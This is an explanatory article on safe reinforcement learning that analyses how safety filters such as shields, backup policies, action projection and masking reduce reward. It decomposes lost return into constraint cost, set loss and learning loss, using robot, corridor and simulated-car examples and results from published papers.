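# Over-conservatism in safe reinforcement learning: why backup policies and action projections lose reward

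## Safe reinforcement learning and the mechanisms that override a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid harm, such as crashing a drone or driving a car off the road. A common way to meet this requirement is to place a safety filter between the learned policy and the machine. The filter checks each proposed action and changes it if the check fails. Researchers from formal methods, the mathematical verification of software and hardware, usually call such a filter a shield. An override occurs when the machine executes something other than the proposed action, and the intervention rate is the share of steps on which this happens. Over-conservatism is the reward that a filtered system loses beyond what is necessary to meet the safety requirement.

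### Learning to drive to a goal

In a simple example, a small robot has to cross a warehouse to a goal, with a crate in its direct path. Its state is its position and velocity relative to the crate and the goal. Twice a second it takes an action, which sets its acceleration and steering until the next decision. After each action it receives a numerical reward, say 100 for reaching the goal and a small negative amount for the energy it used. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy. The task policy is the policy trained to earn reward.

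Training maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give the standard definition in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, where the return from time t is r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts for about 35 if delayed by ten steps and about 21 if delayed by fifteen. An override that makes the robot arrive five steps later therefore reduces the discounted reward for arriving by about 40 per cent, even if nothing else goes wrong.

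The value function V(s) is the expected return if the robot starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a in state s, even if the policy would have chosen a different action, and then follows the policy. A few metres before the crate, steering early to one side may have a higher Q-value than braking to a halt, because after braking the robot has to start again from rest.

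Many algorithms in this field train in an actor-critic loop, where the actor is the policy network and the critic is a second network that estimates Q. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. It then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores more highly. The loop assumes that the robot executed action a. If a filter replaced a with another action, the designer has to decide which of the two the networks should learn from.

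### Expected cost and hard rules

"Safe" has at least two meanings in this literature, and they lead to different algorithms. Both start from the Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. One meaning uses a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal. The goal is to maximize expected return while keeping expected total cost within a budget. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, a policy that collides in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint.

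Methods that aim to keep a policy's cost under a limit mostly work on the training objective. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization keeps each policy update small and its estimated cost within the limit. Neither approach needs a model of the robot's physics, since the policy learns about cost from experience, but that experience includes collisions.

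The stricter meaning of safety is that failure must never happen. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require that, with probability 1, the state never enters a failure set F at any point in a trajectory. In this example, F is the set of states in which the robot touches the crate. They note that this is the limiting case of a constrained process with a budget of zero. Filters built on a trusted model of the dynamics aim to satisfy this rule both during and after training.

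A probabilistic guarantee, which keeps the chance of failure below some small threshold, falls between a soft constraint and a hard guarantee. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, think this standard suits a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional bumps do little damage, better than a car on a highway. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into the same three categories. Only hard guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do.

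Some methods that override actions enforce a probabilistic constraint rather than a hard one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), for example, overrides actions to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen threshold. A policy allowed to crash once in a hundred runs can take risks that a policy under a hard constraint cannot, so the gap in return between the two is not entirely due to over-conservatism.

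### Why a harmless action can be unsafe

Suppose the robot is driving straight at the crate at 4 m/s, can brake at no more than 2 m/s², and cannot steer for now. Its braking distance, by the formula v²/(2a) that Phan and colleagues use, is 4 metres. If it is 3 metres from the crate, it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it has not yet touched anything or broken any rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, and describes such states as ones of inevitable collision. Checking only whether the next state is a failure would let the robot drive into them.

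A filter therefore needs a set of states that the system can stay inside forever. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as one that contains no failure state and that some policy can keep the system from leaving. The maximal safe set is the largest such set and contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the robot without steering, it contains every state whose braking distance is no longer than the gap to the crate. The safe action set of a state contains exactly the actions after which every possible next state is still in the maximal safe set.

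The range of safe actions can be narrow. If the robot is 5 metres from the crate and moving at 4 m/s, it can stop with one metre to spare by braking fully. Each action lasts half a second, so if it coasts for one action, it will be 3 metres away and still need 4 metres to stop, which makes coasting unsafe. Of the accelerations between −2 and +2 m/s², only those from −2 to about −0.94 are safe, so the robot has to brake, but not fully.

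Few real systems permit such an exact calculation. A filter can usually verify only some of the safe states, which form its certified set. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. If the robot can also steer, a filter that accounts only for braking will still reject states from which the robot could have swerved around the crate. In the extreme case, the certified set contains only states in which the robot stands still. Hsu and colleagues remark that this set is easy to find and perfectly safe, but that customers may return the robot because it does nothing.

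### Four kinds of override

The robot is still 5 metres from the crate and moving at 4 m/s, and the task policy proposes full acceleration, +2 m/s². Every filter has to reject this action, but the methods differ in what the robot does instead.

**Action replacement** checks the state and the proposed action, and discards the proposal if it fails. Most commonly, the filter then hands control to a backup policy, a simple controller designed to keep the system safe. Here the backup brakes at −2 m/s², and it would do the same if the task policy had proposed gentle acceleration or coasting. The designer needs a backup policy, a region from which it reliably works, and a model good enough to predict whether the proposed action would take the system out of that region.

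When the safe region is hard to write down, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three current designs of this kind, namely backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Another variant, which Krasowski and colleagues also count as replacement, draws a random action from the verified ones, so the filter must compute the full set of verified actions.

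Designers also choose when the task policy gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched filters, which return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from latched filters, which keep the backup active until a separate release condition is met. This choice determines whether the robot brakes briefly or comes to a full stop.

In **action projection**, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find, among all actions that pass the check, the one closest to the proposed action, usually in Euclidean distance. For the robot, this is an acceleration of about −0.94 m/s², the mildest braking in the safe set. The robot keeps more speed than it would under the backup, but it uses up the spare metre, so only full braking is safe at the next step.

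Projection requires more prior knowledge than a yes-or-no check, because the optimiser needs the constraint in a form it can search. One such form is a control barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the certified set and zero on its boundary. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and tightens the limit as h approaches zero. For the robot, h can be the gap to the crate minus the braking distance. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the search becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. With model predictive control, the optimiser instead plans several steps ahead and accepts a first action only if the plan ends in a set where the system can remain safely.

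**Action masking** limits the policy's options before it chooses. The filter uses only the state to compute a set of verified actions, and the policy picks from that set. If the robot could choose only among accelerations of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 m/s², the mask would leave −2 and −1. A policy that had given these two actions probabilities of 10 and 20 per cent would now choose them with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The designer must be able to compute a reasonably large part of the safe action set in every state, which is harder than checking a single proposed action.

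This is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole action range onto a smaller box of verified actions, and require both to have the same centre. No such box exists in the robot's present state, because any interval centred on zero includes coasting, which is unsafe.

**Learned correction** takes the substitute action from a trained network and can work from data alone. In Goodall and Belardinelli's model-free version, the system learns a backup policy and a safety critic alongside the task policy. The backup policy is trained to minimise the probability of a violation. The critic estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. When this estimate exceeds a threshold, the backup policy acts instead. The robot might learn to brake lightly and swerve, for example, without anyone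 programming that manoeuvre. The safety guarantee is only as good as the critic's estimate, which is poor early in training.

Learned and computed corrections can also work together. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Cheng and others in which a network predicts the correction a barrier function would impose and applies it in advance. The optimiser then corrects any action that is still unsafe, so the network saves computation without weakening the guarantee.

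### Where these mechanisms come from

Handing control to a trusted backup predates reinforcement learning's use of the idea. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture as a remedy for factories that avoided updating their software because an error could stop production. New control software ran under supervision, and a trusted safety controller could take over. In one demonstration, the audience could insert arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum without degrading control of the pendulum.

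Sha and colleagues used pairs of controllers that behave differently but both meet the plant's requirements, so the fallback can keep doing the job, though less well. The backup in a reinforcement learning system is often much cruder, such as a brake or a hover, and much of the concern about lost reward seems to start there. According to Phan and colleagues, traditional Simplex also left the backup in charge permanently once it took over. Their version retrains the neural controller while the backup is active and then returns control to it.

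Shields came from formal methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) adapted an earlier proposal by Bloem and others to learning agents. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then turns the two into a game against a hostile environment and computes every position from which the system can avoid violating the requirement, whatever the environment does.

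Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this planning ahead with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and an open valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions (masking) or correct the learner's choice afterwards (replacement). Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its coarse model, but it must still forbid anything that could go wrong in some environment consistent with that model.

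Projection comes from control theory, where Wieland and Allgöwer published on control barrier functions in 2007. Safety layers brought the idea into neural networks. OptLayer, which Pham and others introduced in 2018, adds a constrained optimisation to the end of the policy network to convert any output into a safe action. It handles only linear models and constraints, but this was enough for a robot arm to avoid collisions.

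### The complaint about lost reward

Engineers have long complained that such mechanisms keep systems safe at the expense of the task. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. The United States Air Force faced the same problem with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when a crash is imminent. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot had warned that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

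Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter loses no reward in the long run. They describe a common belief that hard constraints during training disturb learning and limit how good the final policy can become, and they reject it as a general rule. However, working filters certify less than the maximal safe set, and training ends after a finite number of steps, so the proof does not establish how much reward an actual system loses. Oh and colleagues also cite reports of task policies that do not account for the filter and repeatedly propose unsafe actions, which makes the machine jerk back and forth between the policy's action and the filter's. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, replacing unsafe actions earned more reward on average than projecting them, so the smallest correction does not always lose the least reward.

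## When a safety filter costs reward and when it costs none

If the quickest route to a goal is dangerous, a safe robot has to avoid it and will earn less reward than an unsafe one, however good its filter is. Over-conservatism is the reward lost beyond this unavoidable amount. The difference in return with and without the filter combines the reward lost to the safety requirement with the reward lost to faults in the filter and the training, so it does not measure over-conservatism.

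### Splitting the lost return

To separate these, one needs four expected returns, all from the same starting state:

- **J_best** is the return of the best policy of any kind, safe or unsafe.
- **J_safe** is the return of the best policy that never fails.
- **J_filter** is the highest return that any task policy could earn with this particular filter in place.
- **J_exec** is the return that the system actually earns, with its trained task policy and its overrides.

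The total loss is the gap between J_best and J_exec, which splits as follows:

J_best − J_exec = (J_best − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_filter) + (J_filter − J_exec)

The first bracket is the constraint cost, the return given up because the best policy overall is unsafe. No filter can recover it. The second is the set loss, which a better filter could recover. It arises when the certified set is smaller than the maximal safe set, so the filter rules out some safe behaviour. The third is the learning loss, which arises when the trained policy makes poor use of what the filter allows, and which better training could recover. Over-conservatism is the sum of the set loss and the learning loss.

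For a valid filter, meaning one that never lets an unsafe action through, none of the three terms can be negative. Safe policies are a subset of all policies, so the best safe policy cannot earn more reward than the best policy overall. Everything the robot does behind a valid filter is safe, so J_filter cannot exceed J_safe. The executed policy is one of those the filter allows, so J_exec cannot exceed J_filter. The robot must start inside the certified set, because outside it the filter may have no verified action.

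The second step fails if the filter lets unsafe actions through, as a learned safety critic may do when it underestimates the risk in some states. The robot can then earn some of the return that the requirement was meant to rule out, so J_filter can rise above J_safe and the set loss can become negative. The same filter may be too strict in other states, and the two errors can cancel in the average return. Because such a filter can appear to lose no reward, its return is hard to interpret without a count of its violations.

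### An illustration with three routes

The numbers in this invented example only illustrate how the terms behave. A robot has to cross a corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 20, and there is no discounting. The straight path takes 4 steps but runs through a forbidden cell. A safe path through a narrow gap beside the cell takes 6 steps. The filter cannot verify that the gap is safe, so it allows only a wide detour of 10 steps. The task policy keeps proposing the straight path, and the filter stops the robot at the edge of the forbidden cell every time, until the episode ends at step 30.

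| Behaviour | Steps | Return | Loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path (best policy) | 4 | 16 | – |
| Narrow gap (best safe policy) | 6 | 14 | 2 (constraint cost) |
| Wide detour (best policy this filter allows) | 10 | 10 | 4 (set loss) |
| Halted at the forbidden cell (executed policy) | 30 | −30 | 40 (learning loss) |

The robot loses 46 reward in total, of which the safety requirement accounts for 2. An engineer who compared it with an unfiltered robot on the straight path might attribute all 46 to the safety requirement.

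The right repair depends on which loss is large, and repairing one part can shift the loss to another. Suppose the engineer installs a perfect filter that can verify the gap, but does not retrain the policy. The robot still proposes the straight path, halts, and earns −30. The set loss falls from 4 to 0, but the learning loss rises from 40 to 44. If the engineer instead keeps the old filter and retrains the policy until it learns the detour, the return rises to 10 and only the set loss of 4 remains.

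The retrained robot also triggers no overrides, because it never proposes an action that the filter rejects. A low intervention rate therefore doesn't prove that a filter reduces reward only slightly, since the policy may have learned to avoid safe routes that the filter would have blocked.

### When breaking the rule pays

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the unsafe agent did better. In the Refuel task, a rover earns a reward of 10 for crossing a 6-by-6 grid to the opposite corner. Every move uses energy, the battery holds at most 8 units, and the rover can recharge at fixed stations. The rover has only noisy information about its position and battery, and its movements are uncertain. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode.

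The shield in this task allows only actions after which the rover can still be certain of avoiding failure and eventually reaching the goal. Just before the rover might stray too far from a station, the shield forces it to back up and recharge. The rover may need several attempts before its moves turn out well enough to reach the goal. Very short episodes left no time for this, so the shielded rover never reached the goal in them. The unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and reached the goal in under 13 steps in many runs, but not all. Its advantage faded as the episodes grew longer, because the shielded rover had more chances to reach the goal.

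Most of this gap looks like constraint cost, since the unshielded rover gained reward by taking a risk that the requirement forbids. Carr and colleagues did not compute the best safe policy for short episodes, so some of the gap could have another cause. Their shield guarantees safety over an unlimited horizon, so it blocks a move that could strand the rover at step 20 even if the episode ends at step 13. The reward lost to such a block is constraint cost if the requirement covers all future time. If the requirement covers only the episode, the lost reward is set loss, and a shield computed for a fixed number of steps could avoid it.

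In other tasks, the policy that earns the most reward is already safe, so enforcing safety doesn't lower the highest achievable reward. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark that includes both kinds of environment and called this kind reward-aligned. In the reward-aligned environments, their filtered agents learned about as fast as the unfiltered baseline and earned similar or higher final rewards, with no safety violations.

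A filtered agent can even earn more reward than an unfiltered one, as Carr and colleagues found in a maze task called Obstacle, where stepping on a trap carries a penalty of 1,000. An unshielded agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the shielded agent received the goal reward much more often early in training and learned faster. This does not make the constraint cost negative, because an unfiltered agent also has a learning loss, and its return may be far below J_best. Most experiments in this field compare two trained agents, so they measure none of the three terms directly.

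### The theorem for a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that both avoidable terms can vanish in the long run. Their rule is that failure must never happen. In each state s of the maximal safe set, a safe policy may use only actions in the safe action set A_safe(s). Any other action has some chance of taking the system out of the maximal safe set, where every policy has some chance of failing. The policies that keep to A_safe(s) are therefore the only ones that satisfy the rule from every state in the maximal safe set.

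A perfect filter is a function φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. In every state of the maximal safe set it meets two conditions:

1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever action a the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

When the warehouse robot was 5 metres from the crate at 4 m/s, its safe accelerations ran from −2 to about −0.94 m/s². A perfect filter would leave a proposal of −1.5 unchanged. If the policy proposed +2, the filter could substitute any acceleration in the safe range, from full braking to the gentlest safe braking, provided that it followed a fixed rule. The definition allows any such rule, so the theorem applies to both backup policies and projection.

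Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the policy may propose any action a, but the next state and the reward both depend on φ(s, a). The learning algorithm stores the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, so in the data, accelerating towards the crate is one of the actions that make the robot brake.

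The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that a perfect filter exists. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. There are also technical conditions that make the expected values well defined. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

- **Safe learning.** The system never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
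- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed dynamics, discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
- **Optimality.** If a task policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then executing it through the same filter gives a safe policy whose return is within ε of J_safe.

As training drives ε towards zero, the set loss and the learning loss together also go to zero.

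### Why the proof works

Learning is safe because the system starts in the maximal safe set and every executed action keeps it there. The filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so an algorithm's existing convergence proof applies to it. The proof's conditions must still hold, including its requirements on how thoroughly the algorithm explores.

The proof of optimality shows that the best return with the filter equals J_safe, the best return of any safe policy without it. A safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter passes unchanged, so its return is the same with and without the filter. The best filtered return is therefore at least J_safe. It is also at most J_safe, because φ ensures that every action the robot executes is safe. Even when a policy proposes unsafe actions, the robot behaves as it would under some safe policy,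 whose return cannot exceed J_safe.

Oh and colleagues write this argument with Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows after the robot executes φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the set A_safe(s). Condition 1 keeps it inside that set, and condition 2 ensures that it reaches every member. One can therefore drop φ and write

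V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] },

which is the equation for the best safe policy in the original process. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values agree in every state. The margin ε carries over because the policy in the filtered process and the robot in the original one go through the same states and collect the same rewards.

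The guarantee holds only if the policy is trained and run with the filter. Suppose the corridor robot learns the straight path without a filter and an engineer adds one afterwards. The policy keeps proposing the forbidden step, and its learning loss never shrinks because it has stopped learning. The reports of machines jerking between the policy's action and the filter's action involve policies whose filters were added after training, so they do not contradict the theorem.

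Removing the filter after training is also risky. A policy can propose an unsafe action and still be optimal in the filtered process if the filter replaces that action with the best safe one. Carr and colleagues switched off their shield, which masks unsafe actions instead of replacing them, after an initial period of training. Averaged over six tasks, agents that suddenly lost the shield committed 1,867 violations in 5,000 training episodes, while agents that kept it committed none. Phasing the shield out reduced the number to 27.

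### What remains when the filter is too strict

A practical filter usually certifies less than the maximal safe set, and the same proof applies in that case. Let B(s) be the set of actions, including any backup action, that a valid filter can output in state s. If B(s) is smaller than A_safe(s), the Bellman equation for the filtered process takes its maximum over B(s), and its solution gives J_filter instead of J_safe. An algorithm that finds the best policy in this process raises J_exec to J_filter, which removes the learning loss but not the set loss. In the corridor, a fully trained robot behind the strict filter would earn 10, and further training would not raise that to 14.

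Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that project unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one. They prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment, so that the policy may propose any action, or the last layer of the policy, so that the policy produces only safe actions. Each safe action projects to itself, so a policy that proposes freely can reproduce anything that a safe policy does. The proof does not require the safe action set to be as large as possible. It assumes that the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which gives every proposal a single nearest safe action.

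Hunt and colleagues made a similar claim in 2020 for agents that learn from camera images. In their system, an object detector locates the hazards in each image, and a formally verified monitor checks the proposed action against those positions. If the action fails the check, the system picks a safe action at random. Hunt and colleagues state that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, then with this guard it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward.

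Oh and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. They cite both of these works but object that neither characterises the maximal safe set, so neither shows that the result is best among all safe policies. The objection is correct. In the system by Hunt and colleagues, for example, the robot can only use actions that the monitor accepts, and the monitor may reject some safe ones. Still, the extra step needed to show this is short, because a filter that passes every safe action has no set loss by definition. The earlier proofs already contain the argument about learning, and Oh and colleagues add the condition under which the filter itself causes no loss of reward.

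None of these proofs puts an upper bound on the set loss. A filter that certifies only standing still is valid, and learning behind it converges at once because the agent has no choice of action. In a 30-step corridor episode, the robot would earn −30, with a set loss of 44 and no learning loss. Oh and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the most permissive filter available. How permissive it can be depends largely on how accurate the model is and how capable the backup policy is.

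### Requirements that tolerate some failures

When a safety rule requires the probability of failure to be zero, a filter can guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Alshiekh and colleagues. For rules that allow failure up to some probability strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct, for every such threshold, a five-state process in which no filter can do both.

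Their example uses a threshold of 0.5. The agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which the requirement permits, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. In any single run, the filter observes the agent in one room and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If the filter allows the fatal action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there.

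The designer therefore has to decide in advance which room may be risky. Heck and colleagues show that there is always a filter that cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. But there are usually many such filters, and they allow different policies, so how much reward a filter loses depends on the task. If the fatal action earns a high reward in the first room and the designer has reserved the risk for the second, the filter reduces reward even though nobody could safely make it more permissive. This problem does not arise under the hard rule, so Oh and colleagues can recommend reusing one filter for any number of tasks with the same dynamics and failure set.

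Heck and colleagues rule out a filter that suits every policy, but a learner can still reach the best return for a particular task if it decides where to take the permitted risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) converts the original problem into a new decision process in which every policy that depends only on the current state corresponds to a safe policy in the original. The best policy in the new process comes close to the best return possible under the probability limit, how close depending on the accuracy of the risk bounds used in the conversion. With exact bounds, it reaches the optimum.

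*ProSh* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a limit d on expected cost, using a learned critic to estimate the cost. If the critic's largest error is Δ, shielded policies that start with a risk allowance of d + 2Δ can match the best return possible under the limit. Their actual expected cost may exceed d by up to 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c), where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.001 could put the expected cost as much as about 0.1 over the limit. That is ten times the limit itself if d is 0.01 per run, so the guarantee is useful only with a very accurate critic.

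### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. It earned reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle and had to avoid crossing the surrounding wall.

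The car's observations consist of 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, and the benchmark provides no equations of motion. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing the maximal safe set cannot handle more than about six continuous dimensions. They therefore trained a neural fallback policy to avoid failure, together with a safety value function that estimates whether the fallback can keep the car safe. From these they built two filters:

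- The **value-based filter** looks up the learned safety value and hands control to the fallback policy if the value is too low. Errors in the network can let unsafe actions through.
- The **rollout-based filter** simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car gets safely to a near standstill. A stationary car in these tasks stays safe, so this filter is valid.

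The task policy behind each filter was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization and SAC without a filter. For unfiltered SAC, an episode ended at the first violation, which penalized violations by cutting off further reward. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

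The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, the two filtered policies ended with nearly identical returns, about level with unfiltered SAC. Constrained Policy Optimization was far behind at 100,000 steps and caught up only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the value-based filter and unfiltered SAC. Constrained Policy Optimization earned almost nothing within the budget, and even after converging it only matched the value-based filter and unfiltered SAC.

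Oh and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks comes from their geometry. In the Circle task, a car that tries to go faster is likely to hit the wall, and the filter removes those wasted attempts from the training data. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to remove.

The comparison of learning speed excludes the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy, which is 20 times the budget for the Goal task. A designer can reuse that policy for many tasks that share the same dynamics and failure set, but for a single task the filtered method used far more simulation than unfiltered SAC.

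The results show that a valid filter need not reduce the return compared with common alternatives. They give weaker support to the claim that over-conservatism vanishes, because nobody knows J_safe for these tasks. If unfiltered SAC fell short of the best safe return, a filtered policy could match SAC and still be over-conservative. The Circle task suggests that this is a real possibility, since unfiltered SAC levelled off well below the return the car reached with the rollout-based filter. The safety constraint itself probably reduced the achievable return only slightly, because hitting a wall ended the episode and all future reward, which left little to gain from driving dangerously.

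The car is also unusually easy to filter, because it can always stop and is safe once stationary. The rollout-based filter needs to reject an action only when the fallback policy could no longer stop or turn away in time, so its certified set may be close to the maximal safe set. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane could be hit from behind. In such systems the filter has to verify a more complicated manoeuvre and may fail to certify many safe states.

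To test set loss directly, one would train the same policy behind increasingly strict filters and measure how the return falls. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter but report results only for the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. Comparing the value-based and rollout-based filters does not isolate the effect either, because they differ in accuracy as well as strictness.

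The theorem also doesn't address how fast the agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, as they are for the car. They found that two set-ups with the same optimum can end training with very different returns. With an algorithm that uses deterministic policies, several runs failed to converge when the filter was inside the policy, but not when it was in the environment. They attribute the failures to action aliasing, in which projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action and hides the differences between them from the learner. In the corridor, the theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm behind a perfect filter will eventually find the narrow gap, but it doesn't limit how many episodes the robot first spends halted at the forbidden cell.

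## Safe sets that are smaller than they need to be

The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes a filter that passes every safe action, which rules out set loss. Real filters reject some safe actions because they rely on a single backup manoeuvre, assume the worst case when the dynamics are uncertain, or simplify the model and the shape of the safe set.

### Relying on one backup manoeuvre

Suppose a car is 9 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the filter's only backup policy is to brake in a straight line. Braking at b m/s² from a speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the filter can certify the state only if v²/(2b) ≤ 9. With a backup that brakes at 8 m/s², the highest certified speed is 12 m/s. With a gentler backup that brakes at 2 m/s², perhaps to protect fragile cargo, the highest is 6 m/s. The car has the same brakes in both cases, so speeds between 6 and 12 m/s are still safe, and the second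 filter rejects them only because its backup never brakes hard.

The filter may also simulate the backup for only a limited time. The car needs v/b seconds to stop, so a look-ahead of T seconds adds the condition v ≤ bT. With a 2-second look-ahead, the gentle backup allows only 4 m/s, because it needs 3 seconds to stop from 6 m/s. The hard backup still allows 12 m/s, since it stops the car in 1.5 seconds. A 3-second look-ahead would restore the gentle backup's limit to 6 m/s, but a longer one would not raise the limit further at this distance.

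*Backup-Based Safety Filters* defines the recoverable set of any backup policy over a horizon T as the set of states from which the policy avoids failure for T seconds and ends in a known terminal set, such as the states in which the car is at rest. The policy must be able to keep the system in the terminal set forever. At T = 0 the recoverable set is just the terminal set, and it grows as T increases.

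*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some policy can always keep the system inside such a set. The backup policy itself can do so, because a car halfway through a successful stop can complete it. The guarantee therefore holds even for a crude backup, though a crude backup gives a smaller set. The filter excludes every state from which only a different manoeuvre would work. At 13 m/s, for example, even the hard backup fails, although the car might have room to swerve. Designers accept this because simulating one policy takes little computation, while computing the maximal safe set is impractical for systems with many state variables.

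Several papers try to enlarge these sets. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes their limited size to the choice of backup controller. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger terminal set and a controller for it, and *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets that several backups certify.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) instead uses stored pieces of backup trajectories to enlarge the set in which a simulated run may end. This can remove the effect of a short look-ahead. From 6 m/s, two seconds of gentle braking take the car 8 metres and slow it to 2 m/s, with 1 metre left, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. If the filter has already stored this state as safe, it can accept 6 m/s while looking only 2 seconds ahead.

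A filter can also reject an action because the backup would fail, even though the task policy would have stayed safe. Suppose a car is about to drive over a railway crossing, and braking on the next step would leave it standing on the tracks. Model predictive shielding, which tests only whether the backup would work after the next step, stops the car before the crossing. A related filter, gatekeeper, also simulates following the task policy for longer before braking. If the car clears the tracks and then stops safely in one of these simulations, gatekeeper lets it proceed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* proves that gatekeeper leaves the task policy unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. Gatekeeper keeps the same guarantee because a verified stop still follows the part of the plan that the car carries out, but the benefit depends on how far ahead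 the filter searches.

### Allowing for the worst case

A filter with a hard guarantee must work in every case its model includes. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road but only at 2 m/s² on ice, and the filter doesn't measure the surface, it must limit the car to 6 m/s on every road. Uncertainty about other quantities may matter much less. On a road known to be dry, a possible error of one metre in the distance reading lowers the limit only from 12 to about 11.3 m/s.

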